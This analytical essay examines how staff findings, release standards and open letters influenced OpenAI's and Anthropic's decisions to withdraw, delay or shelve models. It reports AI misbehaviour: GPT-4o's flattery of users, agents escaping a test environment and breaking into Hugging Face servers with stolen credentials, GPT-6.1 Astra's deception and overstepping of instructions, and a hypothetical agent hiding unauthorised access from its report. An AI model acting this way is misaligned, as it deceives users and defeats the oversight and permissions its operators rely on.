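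OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company wanted, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company later called the decision to release the update "the wrong call".

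The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. The update included an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI also counted such ratings in its A/B tests, so it was judging the model by a kind of approval it had partly trained the model to win. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well in such a test. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

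Managers can't cancel a release every time a tester has a vague doubt, though. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel something is off in 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would have doubts about seven faulty ones and 18 sound ones. The chance that a doubt points to a real fault is then

$$\frac{7}{7+18} = 28\%.$$

This is probably too low to justify cancelling an update, but it is nearly three times the usual rate of faults, so it would be worth taking a week to find out what the testers had noticed. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it could presumably have waited a week.

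The testers can't take credit for the withdrawal under the five-part test for crediting dissent. They had doubts before the release, but OpenAI released the model anyway and changed its mind after two days of watching early use, user feedback and "internal signals". Those signals may have included complaints from staff, but the company doesn't say so. The testers also weren't quite dissenters, because they gave an opinion when asked and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any of them demanded a delay.

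They seem to have had more influence on what came next. OpenAI wrote that their impressions had been "hinting at something important" and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. The embarrassment of a public withdrawal probably did more than their doubts to bring about this promise, but the company learned from those doubts which part of its process had worked.

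### How a release standard turns a finding into a decision

A release standard is a rule, agreed before the results are known, about which findings will hold back a product. Suppose the company with the invoice agent had agreed not to release it unless it caught 95 of 100 forged invoices. The junior tester who found that it caught 60 would only have to report the number. To release the agent anyway, a manager would have to break the company's own rule, which is harder than ignoring a junior colleague's worry.

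OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's rules for some severe risks, including cyberattacks. Under the April 2025 version, the company won't release a model whose dangerous capabilities reach a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, which the company's top leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. If top leadership overrules the group, it has to do so knowingly and may have to explain itself to the board.

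OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6 Astra under the framework in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold.

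It also cited a separate incident, which Chan (2026) describes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing it needed.

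On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model, given the right tools, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still launched it by September 11, after adding the stronger safeguards that the threshold required.

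### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

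The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which is useful in an agent that works unattended. A persistent invoice agent might try a second way of finding a missing order. But it might also borrow an employee's login to get into a system it has no permission to use, and leave this out of its report. The company using it would see the labour savings immediately but might not discover the unauthorised access until much later.

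In its account of the GPT-4o release, OpenAI wrote that it used tests of deception more to track progress than to block a launch. Less than 17 months later, it gave deception as one of its two main reasons for shelving a model. It had promised this change after withdrawing GPT-4o, but the July incident also gave it an obvious reason to worry about agents that exceed their authority.

Reporting a failed test under a release standard takes less courage than dissent, and it doesn't require a petition. Dissenters have to persuade someone to change a decision, whereas the tester is doing assigned work, usually before anyone has made a final decision, and the company has already said that a bad result matters.

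Some researchers at OpenAI may have done both. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) attributes the decision to delay the model to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Either way, the staff findings meet most of the conditions for credit. They came before the decision, the company did what they implied, and the head of safety systems cited them as the reason.

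OpenAI was under other pressures too. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies faced demands to answer for how people could misuse their models. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity. Earlier in September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because so many people were using Astra, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. So OpenAI may have given up less than usual by holding back another model. But there is no evidence that either pressure would have been enough to make it do so without the test results.

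The effect on OpenAI's release schedule was brief, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. If it met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed, a short delay is what the standard was meant to produce. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, describes testing models' alignment before wider release and says the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases.

### Weaknesses of release standards

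A standard is only as firm as the rules for applying it, especially when a model narrowly fails. Suppose a company allows deception in at most ten of 1,000 test tasks, and a model's true rate is 12 in 1,000. By luck, the model would still pass about 35% of the time. If the product team can run the test three times and submit the best result, the chance of passing at least once rises to

$$1 - 0.65^3 \approx 73\%.$$

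The team could do this without falsifying anything. The company would need to decide in advance how many runs count, and preferably give the job to people without a launch date to meet.

A company can also change its rules. Anthropic had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it rolled back this commitment in February 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. Some changes are necessary, because nobody can write good rules for risks nobody has seen yet, but an employee who relies on a rule can't be sure it will still apply to the next model.

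Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. A regulator could set a standard that a company can't relax when a competitor gets ahead. But the regulator would still depend on the company's staff to find many problems, since they usually have the earliest and fullest access to a model.

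### An objection without a failed test

Staff objections may also have helped to stop an OpenAI product that had not failed a published standard. The company announced an adult-oriented chatbot in October 2025 and planned to release it that December. It postponed the release while people inside the company debated whether to go ahead, then halted the project indefinitely. *OpenAI abandons plans for adult chatbot amid internal and investor concerns* summarises a Financial Times report that employees and investors had misgivings.

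This is closer to dissent than the Astra case because staff questioned whether the company should offer the product at all. They objected before the decision, and the outcome matched their objections. But investors also objected, and OpenAI was focusing on its core tools and closing its video generator, Sora, in the same week. The employees probably contributed, but it isn't possible to tell whether they would have succeeded without the investors.

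### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Release standards depend on staff who are willing to report bad results, so how a company treats its safety researchers can affect later decisions. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had also brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

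OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, but did not disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). An employer may have legal or security reasons to withhold such details.

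The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had acted in line with the company's mission and within its norms at the time. Balesni went further in a social media post, saying he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

They disagree with the company most clearly over METR. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the investigation was unprecedented, that the company was developing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. In its statement to Fortune, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging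 Face incident.

These accounts conflict less if OpenAI objected to a particular piece of information or means of sending it, rather than to any contact with METR. Whether the dismissal was fair would then depend on what Korbak sent and what the policy was that day. The company's phrase "clear policies" is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of rules that were still taking shape. Outsiders would need to see the policies and the messages to judge who is right.

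In one of the other two cases, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can follow a model's written reasoning and notice any harmful plans. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, consulted his managers, and removed sensitive details before he shared material. In the other, Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Her account should be the easiest to check, since the company would have records of the request and the access.

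All three deny leaking information for a press article about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor. They say such a leak would have undermined their own work. They also mention an allegation about a shared board memo, which they say the company never raised with them.

The researchers' main concern in the letter is the effect on their former colleagues. They believe the abrupt dismissals, and what the company and others said about them, have made staff afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. Wang told remaining employees that "you could be next, without being told why". OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking out and, according to Chan, replied that the work ahead requires "a high degree of trust". That is also a serious consideration, because a company can't give safety staff access to its most sensitive models and records if it doesn't trust them to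 protect the information.

Colleagues could become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell whether their own conversations with an evaluator are safe. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would help whichever account is correct, because honest staff would know what is allowed and real violations would be easier to prove.

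The dismissals aren't evidence that OpenAI fires people for opposing a release. In their letter, the researchers don't say they tried to stop a particular model. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at about the same time, but nobody has connected that decision to the dismissals. The researchers did ask OpenAI not to go ahead with developments that make its models harder to monitor, and urged it to keep its September promise to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees.

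### "Pacing the Frontier" and Anthropic's delay

More than two months before the dismissals, employees had publicly called for a way to slow AI development. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, and signed by more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These tools would control how fast AI systems take over the signatories' own work of building better AI systems. The dismissed researchers say that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) reports that others came from Anthropic and that vice-presidents at Meta and Google also supported the letter.

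The signatories appealed to a government, which let them avoid the usual objection that a company that stops alone will lose to its rivals. Signing was also fairly safe, since nobody had to accuse their employer of wrongdoing or refuse work. But such a request gives a company no particular decision to make, so the letter's influence is difficult to trace.

Anthropic didn't slow down at first. In mid-August, more than two weeks after the letter, it still insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from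 a huge amount of data.

Amodei said that the decision was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, but smaller-scale research continues.

The letter came four months before the delay, but otherwise it does poorly on the test for crediting dissent. The signatories wanted government support for international tools, whereas Anthropic's delay was short and applied to only one company. The title of Amodei's essay echoes the letter's, which suggests he knew the phrase but doesn't show that the letter changed his mind. No public document or participant seems to connect the two decisions. It is also too early to know whether the delay will last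 as long as promised.

Other explanations are at least as good. OpenAI had already paused some of its training, so Anthropic had less reason to fear falling behind. At a staff meeting in September, Altman had also discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies, after resignations, warnings from former researchers and reports of agents breaking out of test environments. Amodei was also asking for laws that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and it is easier to ask for such a law after accepting a delay of one's own.

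The letter could still have helped. Executives who want to slow down may worry that ambitious researchers will leave for a faster competitor, and hundreds of signatures from researchers and engineers suggest that many would stay. Staff could plausibly influence a decision this way without forcing it, but there is no direct evidence that this happened at Anthropic.

The delay may also have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay as postponing them by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. A small effect is believable because Anthropic's smaller research projects and work at other companies continue. But Amodei's purpose was to gain time for security and alignment. If Anthropic's staff use the six weeks to fix a flaw that would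 have let someone steal the model, the delay could be well worth having.

### What slowed or stopped each model

The two companies had different reasons for acting in each case, and they acted at different stages.

| Model or product | Main reason it slowed or stopped | Stage | Part played by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Use and feedback after release | Already public | Testers had doubts, but managers released it |
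| GPT-6 Astra | A threshold for dangerous capabilities | Before release | Evaluations supplied the evidence |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Shortly before planned release | Findings and concerns led to the decision |
| Adult chatbot | Doubts among employees and investors | After a postponed release | Objections probably contributed |
| Anthropic's next model | A decision by its leadership | Before pretraining | No demonstrated influence |

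Public reaction worked quickly for GPT-4o because millions of people could see the fault. It would work much more slowly for an agent that quietly exceeds its permissions in an accounts office. Test thresholds are better suited to such hidden faults, but only if someone has thought to test for them, and no threshold covered sycophancy in April 2025. Leaders can act earliest, as Amodei did, without waiting for a failed test, but nothing obliges them to do the same for the next model.

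Staff had the clearest influence when they could point to results that the company had already agreed to take seriously, but none of the agreed standards covered job loss. Companies treat a model's ability to do more paid work as progress, and Anthropic included Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index in the model's benchmark results. Anthropic could also use this score as a threshold. For instance, it could promise to warn governments and large customers several months before releasing a model that can do twice as many of the benchmark's projects. The staff who run the benchmark would then have a reason to report the model's effect on workers as part of their job.
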